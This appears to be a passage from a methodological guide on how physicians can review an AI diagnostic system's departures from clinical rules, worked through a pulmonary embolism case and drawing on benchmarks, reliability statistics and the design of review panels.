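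The neurologists reviewed 60 visits by 20 patients. They accepted the AI's suggestions in 104 of 120 ratings (87%), even though the researchers had chosen 13 of the 20 patients because the AI's predictions had not matched the doctor's prescriptions. The neurologists therefore probably did not consider most of these mismatches errors.

There are several reasons not to read the 87% as a success rate. The 104 ratings combine "both" with "AI only", so they do not show how often the neurologists thought the AI was better than the doctor. The AI offered three drug plans at each visit, and in some comments the neurologists accepted only one of them. Getting one of three plans right is easier than getting a single recommendation right. The neurologists could also see the AI's reasoning and the doctor's prescription before they answered. Finally, the ratings concern drug choice, and they apply to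 an ordinary language model with a prompt that doctors had helped write, not to the improved system the paper presents later.

Rajesh and colleagues looked through the written comments for recurring faults, and these findings may be more valuable than the percentage. For example, the model sometimes treated old medicines as current or gave too little weight to which drugs were available locally. A reviewer can accept a decision and still describe a weakness that would matter for another patient.

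For diagnostic deviations, reviewers should answer the four-way question after their first rating, because the question reveals what the treating doctor did. They should also use the validity and harm scales, because "physician only" covers both a slightly worse choice by the AI system and a lethal one.

### When experts deviate in the same cases

Experts' own behaviour is another clue to whether a case allowed more than one answer. *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* (Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT with a tumour board, a meeting at which specialists agree on a cancer patient's treatment. All 30 patients had undergone surgery for cancer of the pancreas, stomach, colon or rectum at a German hospital. ChatGPT had access to the guidelines and answered each case three times, and the majority answer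 was used for the comparison.

The AI system and the board each fully followed the German guideline in 21 of the 30 cases. The paper's totals give this breakdown:

| | Board followed guideline | Board deviated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI followed guideline | 17 | 4 | 21 |
| AI deviated | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Total | 21 | 9 | 30 |

The AI system deviated in nine cases, and in five of them the specialist board had deviated too. In three of the other four, the AI's deviation was minor, meaning that the main treatment was the same and only details such as its duration differed. In the remaining case, the AI's deviation was major and the board had followed the guideline completely.

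Krollmann and colleagues conclude that deviations cluster where the guideline leaves room for discretion. Six of the 14 answers with major deviations across the repeated runs support this conclusion, because they recommended further treatment where the guideline made it optional or allowed monitoring instead. Four others failed to recommend treatment for patients whose risk seemed to call for it, which is harder to justify as discretion.

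The overlap is weaker evidence than it looks. If the AI system and the board had deviated independently, we would expect both to deviate in about 2.7 cases, and an overlap of five or more would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Even when both deviated, they did not necessarily choose the same treatment. These were also treatment decisions, and treatment guidelines probably leave more room for judgment than a diagnostic rule with a numerical cut-off.

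A hospital can check how often its own doctors depart from the pulmonary embolism rule in patients with poor kidney function. If they often do, the rule probably leaves out something important about those patients, and the reviewer should be slower to call an AI system's departure an error. Frequent departures alone don't show that the AI's decision was correct, because a whole department can share a bad habit.

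### Verdicts on Routes A, B and C

The table gives one reasonable set of ratings for the 72-year-old, on the scales from the trajectory audit.

| Route | Validity (0 to 2) | Potential harm (0 to 3) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: stop, using the age-adjusted cut-off | 1 | 1 | Valid alternative, but a close call because of the kidneys |
| B: ventilation-perfusion scan instead of CT | 2 | 1 | Valid alternative |
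| C: stop, because oxygen saturation is normal | 1 for stopping, 0 for the reasoning | 1 | Stopping is as defensible as in Route A, but the reasoning is an error |

Route B is the easiest to defend. Its scan checks for the same clot as the CT, and the patient stays in the department until the result. There is good evidence for this kind of scan from both the study by Wells and colleagues and the Sheffield pathway. The clear chest X-ray also makes the scan easier to interpret. If the result is inconclusive, the patient will need another test, and the delay will probably cause no lasting harm.

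Physicians could still disagree about Route B. Some believe doctors have exaggerated the danger of modern contrast dye to the kidneys and would prefer a fast CT even at a clearance of 28, so they might give Route B's scan a validity score of 1. A harm score of 2 would be fair if the hospital could not do the scan until the next morning and the system had not suggested treating the patient in the meantime.

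Route A is harder to judge. If the patient's creatinine clearance were above 30, the patient would resemble those in the study by Righini and colleagues, and the reviewer would give a 2 for stopping at a D-dimer of 650. Because the clearance is 28, the reviewer has to decide whether the study's evidence still applies. Poor kidney function tends to raise the D-dimer even without a clot, so 650 is probably at least as reassuring as it would be in a patient with healthy kidneys. This argument is plausible but untested, and the pulse of 104 still needs an explanation.

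A physician who refuses to rule out a clot with an untested cut-off could reasonably give Route A a 0. The harm score depends on the same disagreement. If the chance of a clot is close to the one in 331 that Righini and colleagues found, serious harm is only a theoretical possibility and the score should be 1. If it is closer to the 23.2% that the Christopher Study found among all "unlikely" patients with a raised D-dimer, stopping could be fatal and the score should be 3. Two reviewers who disagree about Route A probably disagree about the chance of a clot, so each should write down their estimate of it.

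In Route C, the system makes the same decision on the same evidence as in Route A, so stopping deserves the same score. However, the decision is defensible only by an argument the system did not make. The system relied on normal oxygen saturation, which alone cannot rule out a clot. In Cao and Chen's terms, it closed the case without satisfying its obligation to exclude a clot.

How to count Route C depends on the scoring method. Chen and colleagues score a decision by its lowest-scoring part and count diagnostic and factual claims as parts, so an unsupported claim that the saturation excludes a clot would make the whole decision unacceptable. Reviewers using their form also judge whether the recommended action is unsafe, regardless of the evidence the system cited. A hospital should keep both answers, using the action score to assess the danger to this patient and the reasoning score to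 assess the possible danger to later ones.

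## Judging whether the alternative was more efficient

Reviewers should rate efficiency only for deviations they have already accepted as valid, and leave that part of the form blank for errors. Skipping a CT scan saves the price of the scan whether or not the patient has a clot, so if reviewers rated efficiency first, some of the highest-rated decisions would be ones that sent sick patients home untested.

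A valid alternative can still be riskier than the step it replaced, so the reviewer also has to check that it was equally safe. The reviewer should compare it with CT's results in practice, which are imperfect. In the Christopher Study, 1.3% of untreated patients whose CT showed no clot in the lungs had a clot there or in the deep veins within three months. Those patients started with a higher risk than the 72-year-old, so the figure is only a rough guide to how safe the alternative has to be.

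### What to count

The table compares Routes A and B with the CT the rule prescribed. Route C included the same tests as Route A, so its entries would be identical.

| What to count | Route A: stop after the D-dimer | Route B: ventilation-perfusion scan |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | One fewer | The same number, or one more if the scan is inconclusive |
| Money | Saves the price of a CT | Depends on local prices and any repeat test |
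| Time to diagnosis | Shorter, if there is no clot | Often longer, especially at night |
| Radiation | None | Some, usually less than CT |
| Invasive procedures and contrast dye | Avoids the dye | Avoids the dye |
| False positives | None, because there is no scan | Possible, as with CT |
| Missed disease | A clot, or another condition that CT would have shown | Mainly another condition that CT would have shown |

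The same item can matter more for one patient than another. Radiation is a smaller concern at 72 than at 25, because the cancers it causes usually take many years to develop. A scan can also reveal things nobody was looking for. In an example from the chest-pain study by Wu and colleagues, the CT that found clots in a 55-year-old man's lungs also showed several tiny nodules. Such findings can lead to more scans, which the first visit's bill does not include.

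Route B avoids the dye but may take longer, so whether it is more efficient depends on how much dye exposure and time each matter for this patient. The reviewer should record the two separately, because a single efficiency score would hide how they were weighted.

### The testing threshold

Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, showed how to weigh a test's benefits against its harms on one scale. Their testing threshold is the probability of disease at which testing a patient is as good as not testing. Below that probability, testing does more harm than good on average, even if the test is free.

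Suppose a patient has probability p of having the disease. Testing helps if the disease is present, the test detects it and treatment works, so the expected benefit is p × S × B. Testing can do harm directly, or through a false positive that leads to needless treatment, so the expected harm is T + (1 − p) × F × R. Setting the two equal and solving for p gives:

threshold = (F × R + T) / (F × R + S × B)

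The table explains the letters and gives a round number for each, chosen only to illustrate the calculation for CT and pulmonary embolism.

| Letter | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| S | Share of patients with a clot whom CT detects | 90% |
| F | Share of patients without a clot whose CT is falsely positive | 5% |
| B | Share of patients with a clot whom treatment saves from serious harm | 20% |
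| R | Share of patients without a clot whom treatment seriously harms, mostly by bleeding | 2% |
| T | Share of patients whom the scan itself seriously harms | 0.1% |

With these values, the threshold is (0.001 + 0.001) / (0.001 + 0.18), or 1.1%. A patient with a 3% chance of a clot should have the scan, and one with a 0.5% chance should not.

The threshold differs between patients. If poor kidney function raised the scan's risk from 0.1% to 0.4%, the threshold would rise to 2.8%. If treatment prevented serious harm in only 10% of patients with a clot, perhaps because their clots were small, the threshold would be 2.2%. The 2% limit that Kline and colleagues chose for PERC is in the same range.

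A reviewer can use the formula with approximate values. If two physicians disagree about whether a scan was worthwhile, each can fill in the table, and the row where they differ most will often explain the disagreement.

### Route A in 1,000 patients

The best evidence for Route A is ADJUST-PE, the study by Righini and colleagues. Among 2,898 patients not judged to be at high risk on clinical assessment, 817 had a D-dimer below 500. Another 337 (11.6%) had a result between 500 and their age-adjusted cut-off, and the newer cut-off spares these patients a scan. Of the 331 analysed, one had a clot within three months, a rate of 0.3% (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 1.7%).

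Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients aged 72 with healthy kidneys, an "unlikely" Wells score and a D-dimer between 500 and 720. It can scan all of them, as the coded rule prescribes, or stop testing, as Route A did. The table uses the illustrative values above, first with the observed clot rate and then with its upper limit.

| Per 1,000 patients | Observed rate (0.3%) | Upper limit (1.7%) |
|---|---|---|
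| Scans avoided by stopping | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Clots missed by stopping | 3 | 17 |
| False-positive scans avoided | 50 | 49 |
| Patients whom scanning would seriously harm | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Patients whom scanning would save from serious harm | 0.5 | 3.1 |
| Better option | Stop | Scan |

Route A is clearly more efficient. At the observed rate, stopping avoids about 330 scans for each clot it misses. Scanning everyone would find about three clots and produce about 50 false positives, so most of the patients who then took blood thinners would not need them.

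At the upper limit of 1.7%, stopping avoids only about 59 scans per missed clot, and scanning prevents more serious harm than it causes. The conclusion changes even though 1.7% is well within the 3% that Righini and colleagues had set as acceptable. Stopping at a cut-off can therefore meet the study's safety limit and still, by a reviewer's own estimates, cause more serious harm than it prevents.

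The upper limit is a pessimistic assumption. If 1.7% of these patients had a clot, a study of 331 patients would find one or none only about 2% of the time. "More efficient" is therefore the better verdict for patients like those in the study, and the reviewer can add that a larger study might overturn it.

Three-month follow-up counts only the clots that were diagnosed. If the doctors had scanned all 331 patients, they would probably have found more than one clot, including some small ones that would have dissolved unnoticed. Treating those would expose patients to a risk of bleeding for little benefit, so counting every clot that CT would have found can exaggerate the harm of stopping.

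The original 72-year-old is a harder case because the patient's creatinine clearance is 28. At a scan risk of 0.4%, scanning 1,000 such patients would seriously harm about five, so stopping would be better even at the upper limit. But that limit comes from patients with better kidney function, so the true rate in this group could be higher. CT may also be the wrong comparison, since Route B's scan doesn't use the dye. The reviewer should record Route A as a valid alternative for this patient but its efficiency as unproven.

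Across a whole emergency department, the age-adjusted cut-off saves scans only for the minority of patients whose results fall between it and the fixed cut-off. In ADJUST-PE, this was 11.6% of lower-risk patients, or 116 fewer scans per 1,000. The savings were larger among the 673 lower-risk patients aged 75 or over. The fixed cut-off ruled out embolism in 43 of them and the age-adjusted one in 200, which is about 233 fewer scans per 1,000.

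### Microsoft's measure of accuracy and cost

Benchmarks for diagnostic AI usually measure efficiency in dollars. In Microsoft's benchmark of difficult published cases, Nori and colleagues charge $300 for each visit. A visit covers any number of consecutive questions about the patient's history and examination, and ends when the physician or AI system orders a test. A language model translates each order into American billing codes, and the software looks up their prices in one large health system's 2023 price list. The lookup found a price for more than 98% of orders, and a language model estimated the remaining prices.

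The 2025 results are mainly of historical interest because newer models have replaced the ones in the table. MAI-DxO, the simulated panel of physicians, ran on OpenAI's o3.

| 2025 results | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 generalist physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
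| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

When given a budget, MAI-DxO was slightly more accurate than o3 alone at less than a third of the cost. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. o3 alone investigated possible antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain MRI and an EEG, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests, confirmed the answer with a targeted test, and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

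Weaker models sometimes spent less on tests because they considered fewer possible diseases, so they never ordered the tests that would have confirmed or excluded the right one. Nori and colleagues call this a false economy. In a flagged case, a reviewer can check whether the AI system considered the disease that the skipped test was meant to find.

Microsoft published newer results in *Science* on 22 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of the 304 complex cases. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On a second set of more typical emergency cases, which are closer to what a hospital would review, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%, so the system was about 1.7 times as accurate. Lapid (2026) reported in *Microsoft develops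 AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases.

A version of MAI-DxO tuned for cost scored 81% on the complex cases at less than half the estimated cost of the comparison systems. If the two-point drop from 83% is real, it amounts to about six more wrong diagnoses in 304 cases. Whether the saving justifies those errors depends on which conditions are missed. Missing a slow-growing tumour for a week is much less dangerous than missing a clot in the lung, but both count equally in average accuracy.

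*SDBench*, the benchmark's project page by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, describes scoring every case on both accuracy and cost. With separate scores, a hospital can reject a cheap but inaccurate system before comparing prices. However, a cheap alternative route can look successful because of a single result that the benchmark's Gatekeeper invented, which makes the cost figures less reliable.

The 2025 benchmark also contained no patients who were healthy or had a harmless condition, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false positives. This matters for efficiency because, in the 1,000-patient example, half of the harm from scanning came from treating people who had no clot.

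### Chest-pain cases against emergency physicians

In the November 2026 chest-pain study, Wu and colleagues priced tests at average rates for Medicare, the American public insurance for older people. A heart tracing costs $15, a chest X-ray $33, a blood draw $45 and a CT scan of the chest arteries $281. Questions and examinations are free. Hospital charges are typically three to four times higher than these Medicare rates.

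At the Medicare price, Route A saves $281,000 per 1,000 patients. That is about $93,000 saved for each missed clot at the rate observed in ADJUST-PE and $16,500 at the upper limit. A hospital that used its own charges could report a saving three or four times as large from the same scans and missed clots.

Wu and colleagues compared four emergency physicians, working in the same environment, with nine models on 307 cases. An LLM judge scored each diagnosis from 1 to 5. A dangerous miss is a case in which the patient had a time-critical condition, such as a heart attack or pulmonary embolism, and the diagnosis scored 2 or less. The table shows the physicians and three of the models.

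| | Mean score | Dangerous misses | Cost per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 3.41 | 24.8% | $105 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 3.21 | 22.4% | $379 |
| Lingshu-32B | 2.68 | 49.6% | $123 |
| Emergency physicians | 2.70 | 33.6% | $613 |

Qwen3.8-27B and Lingshu-32B cost almost the same, but Lingshu-32B missed twice as many dangerous diagnoses. A hospital that compared only costs would think they were equally efficient.

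Qwen3.8-27B did better than the physicians on all three measures, but this is weak evidence about emergency doctors in general. The four physicians all worked at one hospital in Hangzhou, China, and read machine-translated American records in an unfamiliar program. Each saw a different set of cases, and their rates of dangerous misses ranged from 25.6% to 50.0%. Wu and colleagues attribute the physicians' high costs partly to defensive medicine, which means ordering extra tests to protect against blame.

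Most models' spending depended little on what was wrong with the patient. In the main test of ten models on 400 cases, their typical bill was close to $341, the combined price of an ECG, a blood draw and a chest CT. Qwen3.8-27B was more selective, with a median bill of $341 for patients with pulmonary embolism and medians between $60 and $276 for every other group. However, its median was only $193 for patients with a torn or enlarged aorta, which the same CT would have shown, so some of those savings probably came from skipping scans it should have ordered.

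In Microsoft's 2025 benchmark, the more accurate models working alone tended to spend more, but in the chest-pain benchmark, higher spending did not bring better scores. This difference may arise because rare diseases often need a specialised test to confirm them. Either pattern may not hold for a particular hospital's patients.

### What dollar totals leave out

A bill for tests doesn't include the cost of missed diagnoses. Lingshu-32B's $123 per patient, for example, leaves out later care for patients whose heart attack or clot it missed. The more often a system misses such a diagnosis by skipping a test, the more its testing bill understates the total cost of care.

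Comparing costs also leaves out time. Two routes with the same bill can differ by many hours, which matters much more to a patient with a torn aorta than to one with heartburn. Nori and colleagues add invasiveness, risk, discomfort and local availability to the list, along with practical demands such as equipment maintenance, the physician's reporting time and the patient's travel. Price is a poor substitute for some of these. For example, a lumbar puncture may cost less than an MRI, but it requires a needle in the patient's spine.

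Replaying a recorded case can add costs that would not exist in real care. The chest-pain environment charges for every test a model orders, even if the record has no result to return. Depending on the model, 32% to 84% of spending went to tests that returned no result. When Wu and colleagues removed these charges, the ratio of the most expensive model's cost to the cheapest's fell from 4.0 to 2.8, and seven of the ten models changed position in the cost ranking.

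This method is particularly biased against deviations. If the original doctors ordered a CT for the 72-year-old, Route B would be charged for a ventilation-perfusion scan that returned no result, and then perhaps for the CT as well. Route B would look wasteful even if a real scan would have answered the question. A hospital that uses replayed cases should calculate each bill with and without the charges for missing results, and treat a deviation's cost as unknown if the two calculations lead to different conclusions.

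### Scans that doctors order against advice

Researchers can also study efficiency through doctors' own deviations from decision rules, because hospitals have the results of the extra tests. *Yield of CT Pulmonary Angiography in the Emergency Department When Providers Override Evidence-based Clinical Decision Support* (Yan, Ip and colleagues, 2017) examined 2,993 CT scans for suspected pulmonary embolism at an American teaching hospital between 2011 and 2013. When a doctor ordered a scan for a patient with a Wells score of 4 or less, software recommended a D-dimer test first, but the doctor could override this advice.

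| | Scans | Scans that found a clot | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor followed the advice | 2,404 | 270 | 11.2% |
| Doctor overrode the advice | 589 | 25 | 4.2% |

The yield is the share of scans that found a clot. After the researchers adjusted for patients' risk factors, the odds of finding a clot were still about half as high when doctors overrode the advice as when they followed it. In 563 of the 589 overrides, the doctor had not ordered a D-dimer, and all 25 clots were in this group. The other 26 patients had a normal D-dimer and no clot, but with so few patients, the true rate of clots could still be about 11%.

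This is good evidence that the overrides were less efficient as a group, but part of the gap comes from how the groups were defined. Patients with a low score could enter the first group only if their D-dimer was raised, while the override group included people whose D-dimer would have been normal if measured.

The 4.2% yield is also higher than all the thresholds above, which ranged from 1.1% to 2.8%. By those thresholds, the average override was better than sending the patient home untested. Skipping the D-dimer was probably wasteful, since the test would have cleared some of these patients without a scan. How many is unknown because nobody ran it.

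The average is also a poor guide to any single patient's risk. Suppose that 100 of the 589 patients had a 15% chance of a clot and the other 489 had a 2% chance. Doctors would then expect to find about 25 clots, which is about how many they found, yet scans of the 100 higher-risk patients would have had a higher yield than scans that followed the advice. A reviewer therefore needs to estimate the individual patient's chance of a clot from the information available to the doctor or AI system at the time.

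Some overrides may even save time. Surgery raises the D-dimer for days or weeks, so a patient who had a major operation last week will almost certainly have a positive result. Going straight to CT skips a test that was very unlikely to change the plan. The rule would still flag the decision, and the scan would still count towards the low-yield group.

A clear scan doesn't prove that the order was a mistake. About 96% of the scans ordered against the advice found no clot, but so did 89% of the scans that followed it. A high yield can also be a bad sign, since a doctor who scanned only the most obvious cases would find clots in many of them but miss the clots in other patients.

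Yan and colleagues studied only patients who had a CT. Their results can help a hospital judge an AI system that orders extra scans, but they provide no evidence about deviations like Routes A and C, in which the system skipped a CT.

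## Choosing reviewing physicians and settling their disagreements

Two competent physicians could disagree about Route A, one calling it a valid alternative and the other an error. If the hospital asked only one of them, the verdict would depend on who was available. A review therefore needs more than one physician and a rule for handling their disagreements.

### Why 80% agreement can mislead

Suppose two physicians rate the same 100 deviations as valid or as errors.

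| | Second physician: valid | Second physician: error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First physician: valid | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| First physician: error | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The two physicians agree on 80 of the 100 cases, so observed agreement is 0.80. But each physician rates 80% of cases "valid", so they would often agree even if they rated at random. Both would choose "valid" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and "error" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, which makes chance agreement 0.68. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.375.

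These physicians agreed on 80% of deviations overall, but much less often on which ones were errors. Of the 30 deviations that at least one of them called errors, only 10 were called errors by both. A physician who marked every deviation valid without reviewing any would also agree with the first physician 80% of the time, but kappa would be 0.

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) report a similar gap in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. They had three language models sort grading criteria into types. The models agreed 80% of the time, but kappa was only about 0.43.

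Kappa also depends on how common errors are. If the two physicians still agreed on 80 of the 100 deviations but each judged 50 to be errors, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.60. Kappa is imprecise in small samples. With 100 deviations, the 95% confidence interval around 0.375 runs from about 0.13 to 0.62. A hospital should report the four counts in the table alongside kappa.

Clinicians who judge AI decisions can agree much less than this. In the pilot by Chen and colleagues, ten raters assessed the same 50 suspected errors, and kappa was only 0.16 for potential harm. The raters agreed somewhat more on whether there was an error at all (0.28), but barely more than expected by chance on which decisions were unacceptable (0.04). The LLM judge had already flagged all 50 decisions as errors, so the set probably contained few that were clearly good. A hospital's flagged deviations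 also exclude most of the easy cases, so its reviewers may not agree much more than these raters did.

### How many physicians to use

In *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals*, Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2016) studied how reliably doctors judge whether better care could have prevented a patient's death. Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between cases. For a single review, it was about 0.27 in the British data and 0.23 in the American data. The rest of the variation came from some reviewers being stricter than others and from inconsistency between individual reviews.

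Averaging several independent reviews raises the reliability. If one review has reliability r, the average of k reviews has:

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

At r = 0.25, three reviews give a reliability of only 0.5, and it takes 12 to reach 0.8, a common target for decisions about a single case. The number of reviews needed also depends on the medical problem. In *Profiling quality of care*, the share of variation that came from the patient's record was 0.46 for high blood pressure and diabetes, 0.26 for chronic lung disease and 0.16 for acute care. By the same formula, those conditions would need about 5, 12 and 21 reviews to reach 0.8. Emergency work-ups are probably closest to acute care.

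No hospital can assign 21 physicians to every flag, but a yes-or-no verdict on a fairly clear case needs fewer. In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating* (Forster, Taljaard and colleagues, 2012), 30 physicians read the same 319 reports of patients who did badly after leaving hospital and decided whether medical care, rather than the disease, had caused each problem. The strictest physician blamed care in 68% of cases and the most lenient in 7%, and there was no case in which all 30 blamed care. The median kappa between pairs of physicians was 0.26.

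The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate how many votes it takes to be confident that care was to blame.

| Physicians on the panel | Votes needed for 75% probability | Votes needed for 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | Not possible |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 5 |
| 9 | 5 | 5 |

Three physicians are therefore the smallest panel that can reach 95%, and only if they all agree. But according to the model, care was to blame in nearly half of these cases. If only 10% of deviations were errors and the physicians were equally accurate on average, a unanimous vote of three would mean about an 86% chance of a real error, and a two-to-one vote about 41%.

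The model also assumes that physicians make mistakes independently. If all three learned the same outdated D-dimer cut-off, their votes provide little more evidence than one vote would. Because the model infers the truth from the votes, it cannot detect a mistake that nearly all the physicians make.

Most research panels are small. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 81 studies in which experts decided the correct diagnosis. Of the 63 that reported a panel size, 46% used two experts and 29% used three. The largest panel had nine. Three physicians is a reasonable default for reviewing flagged deviations. The hospital can add more when a single verdict would have large consequences, such as withdrawing the system from use.

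### Specialty and setting

Reviewers should be physicians who regularly make the kind of decision they are judging. In the 72-year-old's case, that means emergency physicians who use the pulmonary embolism rule. They may need a specialist's help with particular questions, such as how much risk contrast dye poses at a creatinine clearance of 28.

*Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, a large English study, recruited 67 experienced generalists, about a third of them recently retired. They could ask for specialist advice and most often wanted a surgeon's opinion. Each doctor reviewed only hospitals they had no previous connection with.

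Outside reviewers have less reason to protect colleagues or defend a system the hospital has bought. But they don't know local conditions, such as whether the hospital can do a ventilation-perfusion scan at night. The coordinator can put those facts in the case file.

There is little evidence that matching specialties to cases reduces disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgments in which 186 physicians decided whether AI answers to health questions met written criteria. Physicians were no less likely to disagree with others when they graded cases in their own specialty. However, the researchers had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases they had graded, so the analysis could easily have missed a real effect.

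Experience doesn't predict strictness well either. Forster and colleagues found no significant link between physicians' ratings and their years since graduation or previous reviewing experience. A hospital has to measure strictness directly by giving reviewers random sets of cases and comparing how often each one rates a case as an error.

### Training on sample cases

In the study by Manaseki-Holland and colleagues, the American reviewers trained for one day. The British reviewers trained for a full day and a half day, with practice reviews at home in between. Both groups worked through sample records and discussed difficult ones. The trainers wanted to leave only disagreements that were matters of opinion, not ones caused by a misunderstood form or an overlooked page.

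A hospital can use the same test. Suppose one trainee rates Route B's potential harm as 2 and another rates it as 1. The trainer should correct the first trainee if they thought 2 was the best score, as it is on the validity scale, but let the rating stand if they think the scan will take too long. The sample set should include clear errors, clearly valid alternatives and close calls, and none of these cases should appear in the real review.

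Training should continue once the review starts. In the suicide-risk study by Bentley and colleagues, where agreement among clinicians was 0.77, each clinician filled in a 30-item form that defined every item. The researchers checked agreement after every 30 conversations and gave the raters feedback. All three raters agreed on 336 of 450 ratings. But all six clinicians worked for the same company, which may have made their standards unusually similar.

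Even well-trained reviewers will disagree. In the data that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed, how strict physicians were overall explained only 2.4% of the variation in judgments. Most of the variation came from how particular physicians responded to particular cases, so replacing the strictest and most lenient reviewers would have made little difference. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the share of cases on which physicians disagreed by just 0.06 percentage points.

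### Rating alone before any discussion

Discussion can make physicians agree more without making their verdict more reliable. In a study from 2000, 13 physicians reviewed the records of 95 hospital patients with serious complications such as kidney failure. They rated each record alone, discussed it with a partner and rated it again. For overall quality of care, reliability between partners rose from 0.35 to 0.58. Between physicians from different pairs, it rose only from 0.14 to 0.17, so a different pair would often have reached a different verdict.

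Partners agreed more than other physicians did even before they discussed a record, probably because they had picked up each other's habits. A hospital can limit this by changing the groups. Chen and colleagues rotated their ten raters so that the same three never worked together in more than one block of cases.

A meeting can quickly produce agreement among experts. In a small pilot of dementia diagnosis reported in *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies*, three experts assessed 11 written cases alone and then discussed them with a facilitator. Average consensus rose from 52% to 94%, but the experts' average confidence in their diagnoses did not rise above its initial 85%.

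Discussion is still useful for correcting factual errors. A reviewer who missed the 72-year-old's creatinine result should hear about it before giving a final rating. Each physician should lock an independent rating, discuss the case if the rules call for it, and then record a final rating. The hospital should calculate kappa from the independent ratings.

### Referring a split to a senior physician

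In the trajectory audit by Chen and colleagues, three raters scored each decision independently, and the median became the verdict. A median stops one extreme rating from deciding the outcome, but it can also hide a serious warning. A decision therefore went to one of three senior physicians if any of the following applied:

- The harm ratings were at least two levels apart.
- The validity ratings ranged from 0 to 2.
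- A rater disputed a critical treatment, discharge or emergency action and gave a specific reason.

The senior physician set the final scores after seeing the three ratings and the reasons for them, but not the LLM judge's rating. The table applies these rules to three possible sets of ratings for Route A.

| Validity ratings | Harm ratings | Median validity and harm | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
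| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 3 | 1 and 1 | Senior physician decides |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 2 | 1 and 1 | Valid alternative |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 2, 2 | 0 and 2 | Error, potentially unsafe |

The last two rows differ by one physician's opinion, which changes the verdict from a valid alternative to a potentially unsafe error. Neither case reaches a senior physician unless a rater raises a dispute. A hospital could also refer every case in which the raters disagree about whether the deviation was an error, but this would create more work for senior physicians.

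In the audit, 23% of decisions met a referral criterion, mostly because of the gap in harm ratings. To check for missed problems, senior physicians also reviewed a random 10% of the remaining decisions. They changed the classification of 2% of these between defensible and unacceptable, or between safe and potentially unsafe. That is only about two of roughly 106 decisions, so the true rate could be as high as 6% or 7%. The senior physicians saw the raters' scores first, which may have made them more likely to agree, so a stricter check would hide those scores.

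Random checks should cover both kinds of verdict. *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department* describes a panel of five emergency specialists who decided by majority vote. A cardiologist settled cases without a majority and rechecked a random sample of the heart tracings that the majority had called negative. The recheck could reveal missed disease but not false alarms. In the English study of hospital deaths, reviewers discussed with an expert every death they thought avoidable, which guards against false accusations but not missed errors.

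### The K Health study

K Health, a technology company, makes an AI system that questions patients by chat before a video visit with a doctor. Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues compared the system's advice with the doctors' final decisions in 461 visits to a virtual urgent-care clinic (*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, 2025). The patients had common complaints such as a cough or a urinary infection. The system's advice matched the doctor's diagnosis and every part of the doctor's plan in 262 visits and differed in at least one respect in the other 199.

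Four physicians, each with at least ten years' experience, reviewed all 199 visits in which the AI system's advice differed from the doctor's decision, and a random 85 of the others. For each visit, two of them independently scored the advice and the decision as optimal, reasonable, inadequate or potentially harmful. If their scores for either were more than one level apart, a third physician reviewed the case and all three discussed it. They tried to reach a consensus, but each recorded their own final score.

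A third physician had to review 114 of the 199 visits (57%) where the AI system and the doctor differed, compared with 2 of the 85 where they agreed. Flagged deviations resemble the visits where the two differed, so a hospital that starts with two reviewers should expect to need a third for many cases.

After weighting the sample to represent all 461 visits, Zeltzer and colleagues found that the AI system's advice was optimal in 77.1% of cases and the doctors' decisions in 67.1%. The reviewers scored the AI system higher in 20.8% of cases, the doctor higher in 11.3%, and both the same in 67.9%. They rated 2.8% of the AI system's recommendations and 4.6% of the doctors' decisions as potentially harmful.

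These results may favour the AI system. The reviewers knew which recommendations came from it, and K Health paid for the study and had its employees conduct the adjudication. The study also left out 133 visits in which the system withheld its advice because of its uncertainty about how urgent the case was.

The researchers calculated the reviewers' mean kappa of 0.756 from final scores, after any discussion. It is therefore not comparable with the kappa of 0.16 in the pilot by Chen and colleagues, whose raters worked alone. The 2000 study of paired reviewers suggests that four different physicians might have reached different verdicts.

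### When to record disagreement as a finding

Before the review begins, the hospital should decide which disagreements it will settle and which it will report. Of the 81 studies that Bertens and colleagues reviewed, only 29 explained how their panels handled disagreement.

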